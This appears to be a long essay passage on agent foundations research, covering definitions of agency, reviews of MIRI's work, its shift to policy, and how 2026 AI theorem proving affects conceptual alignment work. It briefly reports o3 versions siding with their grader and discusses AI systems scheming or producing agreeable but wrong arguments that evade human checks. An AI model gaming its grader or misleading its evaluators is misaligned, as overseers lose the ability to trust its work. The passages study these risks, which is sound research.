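Wyeth calls agents an "empirical cluster" and doesn't expect a sharp definition. When a reader challenged him with a long list of examples, he counted a steered rocket, a nematode worm and the company Amazon as agents, but not evolution. He thought treating the United Kingdom as an agent was only sometimes useful, and that a thermostat was a very weak agent or not one at all. Another reader asked how a theory would exclude the laws of physics, since a thrown ball can be described as choosing the path that minimises (strictly, makes stationary) a quantity called action. If everything that optimises something counted as an agent, the ball would be one too.

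Another objection was that the boundary between an agent and its surroundings exists only in the observer's model. One reader replied that such boundaries are real, though a matter of degree. The bonds between atoms inside a chair are much stronger than the few between the chair and the floor, however anyone describes them. Likewise, when two people exchange comments online, far more information flows within each person's brain than between the two.

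There could be a clean theory of agency even if the concept has unclear boundaries. Biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive, but natural selection still applies to them because it requires only variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction. Similarly, it may be better for agent foundations research to state theorems about definite properties, such as having information about the environment or being able to reach many goals, and worry less about which systems count as agents. The theorem that general agents contain world models already takes this approach.

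### Looking for a proof that the search must fail

People who give up on agent foundations usually do so because they have made too little progress, not because anyone has shown that the goal is impossible. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* (2026) proposes to look for a principled refutation, modeled on Kant's attack on proofs of God's existence. Kant held that there are only three relevant concepts of God: one defined without reference to any universe, one defined as the cause of a universe, and one defined as the purpose behind the order in ours. He argued that none of them has enough content to support a proof.

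To do the same for agency, someone would have to list every level at which agency could be defined, show that the list is complete, and show that no definition at any of those levels can support the results researchers want. The post illustrates the levels with computation. The top level is what a Turing machine can calculate at all. The levels below it are, in order, classes of problems sorted by difficulty, what is practical in our universe, and what particular chips or neurons do. Researchers can find the level of a proposal for aligning AI by asking how different a universe could be before the proposal stopped working, for example whether it would still work with different physics but the same mathematics.

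A small part of this can already be done. If an agent has to predict a sequence of zeros and ones, and every sequence is equally likely, then every method of prediction gets exactly half the digits right on average. A theory of learning that assumes nothing about the universe therefore gives no reason to prefer one method over another. AIXI avoids this result by assuming that simple worlds are more likely, which moves it down a level. A full refutation would have to rule out every such way of avoiding the result.

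The post describes itself as incoherent and in the middle of a major revision, and says its list of concepts is far from complete. Even with a finished version, it would be hard to know that nobody will think of another definition, a difficulty Kant's argument shares. Proving that no theory of agency can do what its supporters hope would also require exact accounts of agency and of those hopes. Church and Turing similarly needed an exact definition of a method before they could prove that the one Hilbert wanted does not exist. Producing exact accounts of agency and of what a theory should do would be a success for deconfusion, whatever the proof then showed. The post acknowledges this and says that either outcome would be welcome progress.

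### Observations that would favour each side

The best evidence for a clean theory would be different definitions of agency that turn out to be equivalent, as definitions of computation did in 1936. Researchers with different starting points would define an agent with limited computing power, then prove that their definitions agree without assuming unlimited power. Ngo's view would also gain strong support if one change to expected utility theory explained several of its anomalies together, such as the $5 and $10 bills, trust in successors and resistance to shutdown. His claim that agency is scale-free should also allow predictions. For example, a law derived from studying companies might correctly predict how large a team of AI agents can get before its members start working against one another.

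Wyeth's view would gain support if each anomaly kept needing its own remedy, as has roughly been the case so far. Logical induction, Payor's definition of a good successor and Thornley's incomplete preferences solve different problems using different assumptions, and none removes the need for the others. Proofs that reasonable conditions on a limited agent contradict one another would also support it, as would evidence that equally capable AI systems make decisions in unrelated ways.

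Slow progress is weaker evidence than either side's critics suggest, since more than a century passed between Linnaeus's classification of species and Darwin's theory of evolution. It would be stronger evidence if researchers said in advance what they expected. Ngo could list the anomalies he thinks one theory will explain, and Wyeth could say which of them he expects to need separate explanations.

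## How the work was reviewed and what became of MIRI's programme

MIRI sometimes made forecasts about its work. In 2016, before outside experts had read MIRI's papers, Soares wrote down how likely they were to be impressed. From 2015 to 2018, MIRI also forecast how much progress it would make in each area of its research. Both sets of forecasts can be compared with what happened, but nobody outside MIRI can make this comparison for its largest research effort, which began in 2017 and which MIRI kept mostly private.

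### A funder's review

The most thorough outside review came from Open Philanthropy, which was deciding in 2016 how much money to give MIRI. MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, to help show what an extra researcher would add. Four were about logical uncertainty, and the fifth was about how a theorem-proving program can reason about itself.

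Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, and two of them read each of the four written results. It also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Only Christiano and Open Philanthropy's Daniel Dewey reviewed the remaining result, logical induction, because MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda and why MIRI thought it mattered.

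Most reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisers' discussion suggested that the five results together were about what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The paper on theorem proving was an exception, because its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it.

The advisers generally didn't think that solving the agenda's problems was crucial for making AI safe. They agreed most strongly that the work was unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI (AI that profoundly changes the world) within 20 years. Ten years later, all the leading AI systems use deep learning, so that scenario now matters most.

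Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It instead gave $500,000 for one year, which MIRI (2016) announced as its largest grant so far. Open Philanthropy thought MIRI had done a lot to publicise the alignment problem when few others were discussing it, and this and its other reasons for the grant were mostly unrelated to the papers. It was also unsure of its own verdict because few people were qualified to judge the work. Christiano, who had thought about these topics for longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI.

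### Forecasting the reviewers

Soares's forecasts appear in an appendix to his reply to the reviewers (Soares (2016), *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*). On average across the four written papers, he gave a 16 per cent chance that an external reviewer would call a paper good, 54 per cent for "meh" and 30 per cent for bad. These averages were about right, but his forecasts for individual papers were less accurate. He gave the theorem-proving paper only a 10 per cent chance of a good review.

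He also expected nobody to find a serious technical flaw. One of the papers was about making predictions when the answers may arrive after very long delays. One reviewer found several gaps in the proof of its main theorem but suspected that the proof could be repaired. Soares agreed that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications.

MIRI had warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, and Yudkowsky explained why in a note written before the reviews. He expected the ideas that eventually make AI safe to have simple cores, perhaps three paragraphs long, that would seem obvious to a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem. He took a difficult proof as a sign that MIRI was still confused about the subject.

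If this is right, a lukewarm review is weak evidence about the quality of the work. Suppose good foundational work would get a lukewarm review 80 per cent of the time, and poor work 95 per cent of the time. Someone who initially thought the work had a 50 per cent chance of being good should lower that to about 46 per cent after such a review. MIRI therefore still needed some other way to show outsiders that its work was good.

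The design of the review also meant that a reviewer who read only one of two related papers could not see what interested Soares about the pair. One paper gave a method for assigning probabilities that respect the logical relations between statements, and the paper on delays gave a method for learning statistical patterns. Soares thought neither was compelling by itself. He was interested in the fact that the simplest ways of doing the two things did not work together, and the attempt to combine them led to logical induction.

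Some of the disagreement was about what to study. One adviser wanted to know whether a particular system behaves reasonably, not whether it would do so with unlimited time. The adviser's example of good research was a correction to Q-learning, a method in which a system estimates the value of each possible action and picks the one with the highest estimate. If two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 or −1, the higher estimate is 1 three times out of four, so the system overestimates the value of its chosen action by 0.5 on average. Double Q-learning removes this bias by choosing the action with one set of estimates and valuing it with another. Researchers later used it to improve real systems.

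Soares agreed that this was good research, but thought machine-learning researchers would do it without MIRI. He traced most of his remaining disagreement with the advisers to two beliefs. He was more pessimistic than they were about aligning a very capable AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and more hopeful that basic research could change what kind of AI people build first. Events so far count against the second belief, since developers have kept using deep learning and MIRI later gave up its own main attempt to find an alternative.

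### A larger grant and a 10 per cent chance

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times its previous annual support and about half of MIRI's budget. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and regarded as outstanding in the field. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. It was also less worried that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement, because it had by then made several other AI safety grants.

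On balance, its advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it was now more confident that the research had *some* real chance of being extremely valuable, which can be enough to justify a grant. That confidence came largely from one expert's opinion of one result, so the size of the grant is weak evidence of what machine-learning researchers in general thought.

In 2017, Dewey estimated that if MIRI's theory of reliable agents reached a high level of maturity, and researchers did little other alignment work, there was about a 20 per cent chance that the theory would significantly help people build aligned AI. Taking other work into account, he lowered this to about 10 per cent. He doubted that anyone could apply such a theory to real systems, and he thought it was more promising to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve.

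Even so, Dewey was excited to support some of MIRI's research, because few others would fund it and he respected its staff. He thought MIRI was about the right size to find out whether the approach worked, and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

Soares replied that the danger lay in early design decisions that look small. He compared them to the decision in the early 1970s to have the programming language C mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length, which has caused security flaws ever since. Contrary to a common impression of what MIRI feared, he thought a careful team trying to build a very capable AI would most likely either fail to build one, or see plainly that its system was misaligned and be unable to fix it in any reasonable time. Theory would then help make repairs possible as well as prevent a hidden disaster.

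Another commenter worried that Dewey's preferred approach looked better only because fewer people had criticised it. Developers have since trained language models on human writing and ratings, so Dewey was broadly right about the direction AI would take. It is less clear whether this training teaches a model to reason in ways people would approve of, given the experiments in which later versions of o3 increasingly sided with their grader.

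### A referee's report from philosophy

Dewey was more positive about MIRI's decision theory, which he thought was a very significant step forward for philosophy. He based this mainly on conversations with a very small number of philosophers who had seriously evaluated it. Few other philosophers supported it, and he attributed this to social dynamics and poor communication. He was less willing to explain AI researchers' lack of interest in the same way, partly because the 2016 reviewers had mostly described the papers accurately and thoughtfully.

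In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) argue for functional decision theory, under which an agent should choose as if it were deciding the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. Suppose a demon shows people two transparent boxes. The left one contains $1,000. The right one contains $1 million if the demon predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the demon is right 99 per cent of the time, people who take only the right box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000. Functional decision theory therefore recommends taking only the right box, even for someone who can see that it is empty.

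The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a journal and later published his comments. He had recommended accepting a resubmission with major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper because it had already been through one round of revision and still had serious problems. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz separates these problems from his own view that the theory is wrong, since he is rarely convinced by the papers he reads in journals. He thought the paper made a significant point but was unclear, was wrongly placed in the existing literature and did not support its main claims with coherent arguments.

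One of Schwarz's objections concerns the claim that agents who follow functional decision theory do better. A person standing in front of the boxes gets $1,000 more by taking both, whatever is in them. Whether the theory does better therefore depends on whether one compares choices in a given situation or results over a lifetime. Lifetime results also depend on the environment, because someone could set out to punish agents who follow the theory. Schwarz adds that engineers could get many of the benefits without a new theory. For example, an agent proud enough to prefer ruin to paying a blackmailer will also refuse to pay under the standard theory.

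His most serious technical objection is that the theory doesn't explain how to reason about what would follow from a false mathematical statement, a gap that logical induction also left. If the theory recommends one box, then by ordinary logic "if it recommended both, the right box would contain a million" and "if it recommended both, the right box would be empty" are both true. Yudkowsky and Soares had called this the main open question for their theory, so the dispute was partly about whether a theory with such a gap was ready to publish.

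*A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's "On Functional Decision Theory"* defends the theory, calling some of Schwarz's criticism unfair and some of it wrong. Another critical essay, *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, notes that academic decision theorists on the whole do not take the theory seriously, but that few of them have discussed it in public. In 2020, however, the well-regarded *Journal of Philosophy* published a defence of the theory by Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein. This supports Dewey's view that communication was part of the problem, because the journal was willing to print the idea once it was presented to the profession's standards.

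### MIRI's marks for itself

MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) collects MIRI's forecasts of its own progress, on a scale from 1 ("limited") through 3 ("modest") to 5 ("sizable"). Soares made the forecasts until 2017, and Scott Garrabrant took over for 2018. The table gives each forecast followed by the mark MIRI later gave itself. Naturalised induction means learning about a universe that contains the learner, and error tolerance includes corrigibility.

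| Research area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 (forecast only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalised induction | 3 → 5 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 | 3 |
| Decision theory | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3 → 3 | 1 → 4 | 1 → 4 | 2 |
| Error tolerance | 3 → 1 | 3 → 1 | 1 → 2 | 2 |
| Value specification | 1 → 1 | 3 → 2 | 1 → 1 | 1 |

Eight of the 15 forecasts were exactly right, and the other seven were a mix of too optimistic and too pessimistic. But in 2016 and 2017 MIRI's forecasts were off by 1 point on average, while predicting that each area would get the same mark as the year before would have been off by only 0.7. MIRI didn't know much about where its next results would come from, which is unsurprising in basic research but makes it harder to plan around a deadline.

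In 2018 MIRI also recategorised its research, putting Vingean reflection, error tolerance and most of value specification under one heading. This raised the share of correct forecasts from 8 of 15 to 6 of 9. MIRI pointed out that the change made its forecasts look more accurate than they had been, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

The marks are harder to interpret. MIRI gave itself the highest mark for logical uncertainty in both 2015 and 2016. Open Philanthropy's reviewers covered the same period and mostly read papers on that subject. MIRI's mark reflected its most important results of the year and included work it had not yet written up, so logical induction probably explains much of the difference between MIRI's assessment and the reviewers' in 2016.

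MIRI rated its own progress lowest on error tolerance and value specification. Open Philanthropy's advisers consistently found these topics more promising than the rest of MIRI's agenda, and academic researchers had begun publishing on them.

### The private research

In 2017 MIRI began a new set of projects that needed engineers as well as mathematicians. The most ambitious was to find a replacement for gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce their errors. The replacement had to work on a similarly wide range of problems and produce systems that people could understand and align, but it could be slower and harder to use. In other projects, researchers looked for parts of thinking that a program could carry out transparently, or tested alignment problems in software. MIRI still described the aim as deconfusion, and said that anyone who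 was not excited by logical induction would probably not be excited by this work either.

MIRI kept the results private by default because it could not predict how people would use them. Soares gave interval arithmetic, in which a computer calculates with upper and lower limits instead of single numbers, as an example of a harmless result. If a room is between 4 and 5 metres long and between 2 and 3 metres wide, for example, its area is between 8 and 15 square metres. This method makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing a similar insight about alignment would not speed up AI. Publishing an insight more like probability theory could. Probability theory was central to discovering the methods that recognise pictures of cats, although it cannot do this by itself.

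Some researchers also found that they shied away from ideas that might be dangerous to publish, and reported thinking more freely in rooms where everyone had agreed to share nothing. But MIRI listed five drawbacks to privacy. Besides the loss of outside feedback and the difficulty for donors, it would be harder to attract and evaluate new researchers, researchers elsewhere would progress more slowly without MIRI's insights, and keeping secrets would take effort and strain relationships. MIRI planned to work hard to offset the recruitment problem, was not very worried about slowing down other researchers, and expected to feel the other three drawbacks in full.

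In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quoted Soares as saying the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. They thought they were moving too slowly, given how soon they expected very powerful AI. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others moved on to new experiments.

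MIRI's phrase "largely failed" described the projects begun in 2017, not the agent foundations research that continued alongside them. In the same update, MIRI singled out two pieces of public work from 2020. Garrabrant's *Cartesian frames* treat the boundary between an agent and its environment as a result of how someone divides up a situation, whereas older models take the boundary as given. *Infra-Bayesianism*, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a theory of how to reason when none of one's hypotheses may be true. But MIRI had expected the 2017 projects to resolve the same confusions faster, so their failure counts against its judgement of which deconfusion research was promising.

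### What outsiders could not judge

Soares did not know whether the project had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the problem was too hard, or because the underlying theory was wrong. Another team could try again if MIRI carried it out badly, but if the theory was wrong, researchers with similar ideas should know where the error lies. Because the technical details stayed private, outsiders could not work out which explanation was right, and they may repeat the same mistakes.

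The policy also made MIRI's own forecasts less useful as evidence. The yearly marks left out research that MIRI didn't expect to publish soon, so from 2018 they would have covered little of its main effort. The remaining evidence was largely MIRI's description of how the work felt to its researchers.

MIRI's funding still grew. According to Longterm Wiki, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $7.7 million in April 2020, including about $1.5 million from a partnership with the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Ben Delo. The grant covered around 60 per cent of MIRI's expected budget for 2020 and 2021. Eight months later, MIRI announced that its main project had largely failed. It can be reasonable to fund a risky project that then fails, but donors in those years had to rely heavily on MIRI's earlier work and on their trust in its staff.

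Outsiders could still have judged MIRI's private research to some extent. In 2016 MIRI let two people from Open Philanthropy review logical induction while it was still confidential. Reviewers with the same kind of access after 2018 could have published their overall verdict without revealing the results. They could also have said afterwards which of Soares's three explanations they found most convincing.

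### From research to policy

MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans but did not find a research direction its leaders wanted to prioritize. In 2023 it shifted its priorities to policy and communication. Malo Bourgon explained in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that MIRI now wanted governments to agree to stop progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understand it much better. MIRI would keep doing some research, but had become more pessimistic about its chances of success unless policy gave it more time.

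GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they expected, and politicians and the public were taking the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted. In a poll in late 2023, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until AI reached roughly human level, which left little time for a theory that had no clear path to completion. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described MIRI's hope for international agreements as only relative, because MIRI still thought the situation was bleak.

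Soares and Yudkowsky went further. They thought people should find ways to make humans more intelligent before trying to solve alignment at all. In 2018, Soares had still thought it quite possible for a small group to resolve enough of the confusion in time.

At least one person at MIRI disagreed with the new strategy. In a note to the same update, this person agreed that MIRI could help with policy in the short term, but thought research was its greater strength. They suggested using MIRI's experience with agent foundations to develop theory for safety standards, and doing more experiments. A reader of the update predicted that MIRI would have little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research.

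MIRI had changed direction before. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He decided that this was wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mainly built communities of people interested in the risks of AI. Agent foundations was its main focus only from 2013 until the new projects began in 2017.

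MIRI's agent foundations team left at the end of June 2024. MIRI said that Garrabrant and the others were leaving to continue as independent researchers. Demski (2024) wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had eliminated the team as part of its change of strategy. By then he had been out of a job for over a month and had not found funding. Dealing with the decision and then looking for grants and jobs had taken up much of his research time that year.

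### After MIRI

People inside and outside MIRI advised Demski to continue roughly the same research, and he planned to keep working on tiling agents. He set up a page where readers could pay for the work directly. He said it would be much nicer to get money from people who think the work is important than to keep justifying it in grant applications, though he did not expect this to become his main income.

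Alex Altair, a former MIRI fellow, leads Dovetail, the most visible successor group, with Alfred Harwood. Dovetail's *Our research agenda* says the group aims to "deconfuse" researchers about AI and help agent foundations find a paradigm. One of its projects is to formalise the arguments that AI threatens human survival, because the current ones are too imprecise to show how to proceed safely. *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* describes an early three-month round that went well enough for Altair to extend it by four months.

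In 2025 the group received a grant from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government body that funds ambitious science. Dovetail used the grant to offer ten-week fellowships in graduate-level mathematics, with a possible extension to a year, and planned for a team of roughly four to six people besides Altair and Harwood (Dovetail, 2025). One fellow, Santiago Cifuentes, worked on extending the theorem that general agents contain world models, and *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks and discussion* lists his work among the fellows' closing talks. That theorem came from outside MIRI's tradition, so the group has been willing to start from other people's results.

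Agent foundations now has its own series of conferences and new groups such as Dovetail and AIXI Labs, so it no longer depends on one organisation. It is still very small, and its researchers no longer have MIRI's reputation and budget behind them, so they have to persuade more funders and academics that the work is worth supporting.

Three of them discussed how to do this in *What's next for the field of agent foundations*. One asked whether the field should become more like an ordinary academic discipline. He thought a good theory of agency might be within reach because people had spent so little time looking for one. He proposed sending junior alignment researchers to assist established scientists in areas such as information theory or complex systems. The researchers would explain the alignment problem, and the scientists would supply methods the field lacks. Approaching these scientists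 would be difficult because he knew of no introduction to the subject respectable enough for an academic to cite in support of a new project.

Another participant thought money would not persuade academics, who would have to see that a problem was interesting, solvable and suited to methods they already knew. He warned that recruits would not help if they used "alignment" as a label for whatever they already wanted to do, or if they refused to accept how well large language models work.

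A commenter compared agent foundations to climate science. Most climate scientists want to reduce the harm from climate change, but a journal does not reject a paper about clouds for failing to say how. The commenter wanted agent foundations researchers to choose their problems for the sake of alignment but study agents for their own sake from day to day. Reviewers would then have to judge whether a result explains something about agents separately from whether it makes AI safer. Open Philanthropy had asked both questions in 2016, and its reviewers' answers were discouraging.

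## What AI theorem proving changes

Agent foundations is still a small field, but its researchers no longer have to prove every theorem themselves. During 2026, AI systems solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI announced the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) and published a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean version came one day after the original proof.

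In six papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. It constructed spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar reports in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026) that the main result also has a Lean proof.

In a similar case in computer science, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method for solving the minimum spanning tree problem, which is to connect all the points of a network using links with the lowest total weight. The method makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". They described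 their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

All of these problems had exact statements before any AI system worked on them. Deconfusion researchers usually have no such statement, and finding one is much of their job.

### What a proof checker can verify

Deconfusion work that uses mathematics involves choosing a question, proposing a definition, proving theorems and judging whether the results are relevant to the original question. Logical induction went through all four steps:

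| Step | In logical induction | What a proof checker can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | How should a reasoner assign probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved? | Nothing |
| Proposing a definition | A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it | That the definition makes formal sense |
| Proving theorems | Some algorithm meets the definition, and its prices converge | Every step |
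| Judging relevance | Does this help anyone build an AI system whose reasoning people can trust? | Nothing |

Lean breaks a proof into tiny steps and checks each one against a fixed set of rules, regardless of who or what wrote the proof. Someone who wants to rely on a theorem can therefore read only its statement and the definitions it uses, even if an AI system wrote a thousand-page proof. This helps a field with few referees. Lean would have rejected the invalid step in Wentworth and Lorell's first proof about natural latents.

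But Lean takes definitions as given. As Altair notes in *Agent Foundations*, a theorem can be mathematically valid even if its axioms reflect nothing real. Suppose someone uses Lean to study the agent that chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and defines the value of an action *a* as:

*V(a) = Σ U(o) · P(o and a) / P(a)*

This is expected utility with the conditional probability written out, so an agent certain to take the $5 must again divide zero by zero to value the $10. On paper the result is undefined, but Lean's standard library defines any real number divided by zero as zero. Taking the $10 then has a value of 0 and taking the $5 a value of 5, so Lean will accept a proof that the agent takes the best action.

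Every step of that proof is correct, but the definition is wrong. It assigns a value of 0 to anything the agent is certain not to do. If an agent had to pay either a $5 fine or a $10 fine, and was certain to pay $5, the definition would assign −5 to paying $5 and 0 to paying $10. Lean would then accept a proof that the agent should have paid $10.

The fault is easy to find in a one-line definition, but it would be harder to find in a theory with hundreds of definitions, especially if an AI system had written most of them.

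Even when a conjecture is famous, someone has to check its formal statement. In *How I Vibed a Proof of Conway's Conjecture*, Abramov (2026), a self-described "math noob", describes using AI to prove a conjecture that John Conway had posed 50 years earlier. The conjecture is about the whole numbers in a system Conway invented, some of which are infinitely large. It states that if *ab = cd*, there are numbers *e*, *f*, *g* and *h* such that *a = ef*, *b = gh*, *c = eg* and *d = fh*. With ordinary whole numbers, for example, 6 × 10 = 4 × 15, and the four numbers are 2, 3, 2 and 5. Lean could check the proof, but Abramov relied on a few people who knew both Lean and the subject to judge whether the formal statement meant what Conway had meant. They could compare it with Conway's own sentence, but nobody has an equally exact sentence about agency to compare a formal definition with.

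Disputes about definitions do arise in agent foundations. Each of MIRI's programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, such as FairBot, cooperates if it can prove a certain statement and otherwise defects. *From modal agents to simultaneous proof search*, a November 2026 post by transhumanist_atom_understander, treats this statement as the program's formal version of "I should cooperate". transhumanist_atom_understander accepts the theorems but found the results disappointing and dislikes the "otherwise". A program that really searched for proofs would have to give up at some point, and it would then defect because it had found no reason to cooperate, even if it had found no reason to defect either. Checking the theorems again would not show whether this rule is a good account of what an agent should do.

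A checked proof may also leave its readers as confused as before. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* discusses an OpenAI result from August 2026. The paper presenting that result explains routine preliminaries at length, then introduces the crucial idea in its fourth section without comment. The reviewer, who works in the field, acknowledges the Lean proof and adds, "But that doesn't give me any understanding." People can use a theorem without understanding its proof, so this hardly matters for many purposes, but it matters more in deconfusion research, where understanding is the aim. The problem may be easy to fix, though, since the reviewer thought a couple more prompts could have improved the paper.

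### Where the questions come from

People chose most of the questions that AI systems answered in 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that two of the Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and set a new internal model to work on the rest. A mathematics institute listed these famous problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. The effort used about 10,000 agents, and solving a problem about the equations of fluid flow cost millions of dollars. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been doing closely related research, publicly questioned whether OpenAI had followed a direction it learned about from his work. The dispute suggests that knowing which direction to take was still valuable.

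In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten other open problems. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* argues that often the only barrier to a result is asking the right question. Once people knew about the ten results, Sol and Fable, two models already available to the public, proved one of them in an ordinary chat window.

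AI systems can help choose questions too. Abramov picked an area of mathematics that appealed to him and asked Claude to find an open problem in it. But Claude only had to find a problem that someone had already stated.

Alvin Djajadikerta, in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, doubts that present methods will lead AI systems to new concepts. He gives the example of William Farr, who mapped cholera deaths in nineteenth-century London and found more of them on low ground. Farr blamed bad air collecting there, but the low districts were also closer to the polluted Thames. An AI system trained on his records could have predicted the next outbreak well without arriving at the idea of a germ, because the records contained nothing about germs. More recently, a model trained on ten million simulated solar systems predicted the planets' orbits accurately but acquired no representation of gravity.

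These examples involve systems that learn to predict data, and the minimum spanning tree result shows that AI can also produce ideas that experts had missed for decades. Djajadikerta worries more generally about how a system would recognise a good new concept. A system can test an algorithm on the problem the algorithm is meant to solve, but it may have little basis for judging a new concept except how well the concept fits existing science, and the best new concepts often fit badly at first.

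Faster proofs also speed up only part of a theorist's work. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) reports being about 50 per cent more productive at mathematics with AI, even though AI often does in minutes what used to take hours. Coming up with ideas for theorems, reorganising the results and understanding them still take time. A theorist who spent a fifth of the working week on proofs would become at most 25 per cent more productive if proofs took no time.

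### Handing over an unfinished agenda

Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argued that research needing decades is worth doing even if very powerful AI is only a few years away. AI systems may soon take over much of alignment research, and people can direct them towards a line of work only as well as people already understand it. People could use even a hopelessly incomplete agenda to direct future systems. Without one, they would have to rely more on the systems' own judgement about what matters. Nesov thought this was especially relevant to agent foundations and decision theory, since other kinds of safety research are more likely to be useful soon anyway.

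Unlike the reason MIRI gave in 2018 for starting early, this one does not require people to finish the theory, but it does require someone to use the agenda. Nikola Jurkovic commented that AI companies will not direct their systems towards research that their leaders don't respect, so theorists should work on their credibility. Wentworth disagreed because he expected the public to still have access to models close to the best, which researchers could use without anyone's permission. Lucas Teixeira replied that the companies would still have far more computing power and might keep most of it for their own projects.

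Mathematical results from 2026 support both sides of this exchange. Few theorists outside the companies could pay for 10,000 agents, but Sol and Fable proved one of OpenAI's ten results with only a chat window.

Another commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, guessed that short timelines make long-term research about ten times less useful. Time spent on theory is also taken from work on present systems or policy. He also worried that if current work on agent foundations is mistaken, handing it to AI systems could entrench the mistake. An AI system told to develop a bad definition of agency could prove thousands of valid theorems about it, and the amount of work might make the definition look better established than it is.

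Nesov's argument is therefore strongest for agendas with criteria for recognising an answer. Before 2016, people could have given an AI system the published conditions for a theory of logical uncertainty, asked for a method that met as many of them as possible, and then checked the proofs. There is no such list of conditions for a definition of agency. For that part of the field, the most useful thing to hand over may be a set of clear cases and conditions rather than a partial theory.

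### Delegating work that people cannot easily judge

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. For some research, they only have to check whether a number has gone up. For what he calls normal science, which includes mathematics, they can use experiments or formal methods. For conceptual research, they can only think and argue. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense because physicists could test it.

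Carlsmith lists the logical induction paper and attempts to formalise agency as examples of conceptual research. The label fits the logical induction paper even though anyone with the training can check its proofs, because the proofs do not establish that resistance to efficient traders is what people should want from a reasoner. Whether the paper reduced anyone's confusion depends on that judgement.

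People have a poor record of agreeing on conceptual questions, as philosophy and politics show, and this makes conceptual research risky to delegate to AI. If people can't tell good work from bad, they can't reliably train an AI system to do good work or notice when it stops. This can go wrong even if the system isn't scheming, because it may have learned to produce arguments that its judges find agreeable. When a similar mistake occurs in work to make AI more capable, the developers see a disappointing result and try again, but a mistake in the argument that a powerful system is safe may become apparent only after the system is released.

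Carlsmith still thinks people have a real chance of automating alignment research safely. He would start with experimental work, which people can evaluate better, and use it to test ways of judging conceptual work. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI assistance helps people find the ones they had missed.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, are more worried. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, they distinguish "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" ones, such as deciding what a paper implies. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, like recognising a bus in a photograph, but human judgement is systematically wrong on others. Training a system on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice, so the remaining mistakes are the hardest to find.

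They also warn that many results can share one mistake. If ten papers support the conclusion that a system is safe but share a definition that has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, there is a 20 per cent chance that all ten fail together. Checking every proof in Lean would not lower that chance.

### How good is AI's research judgement?

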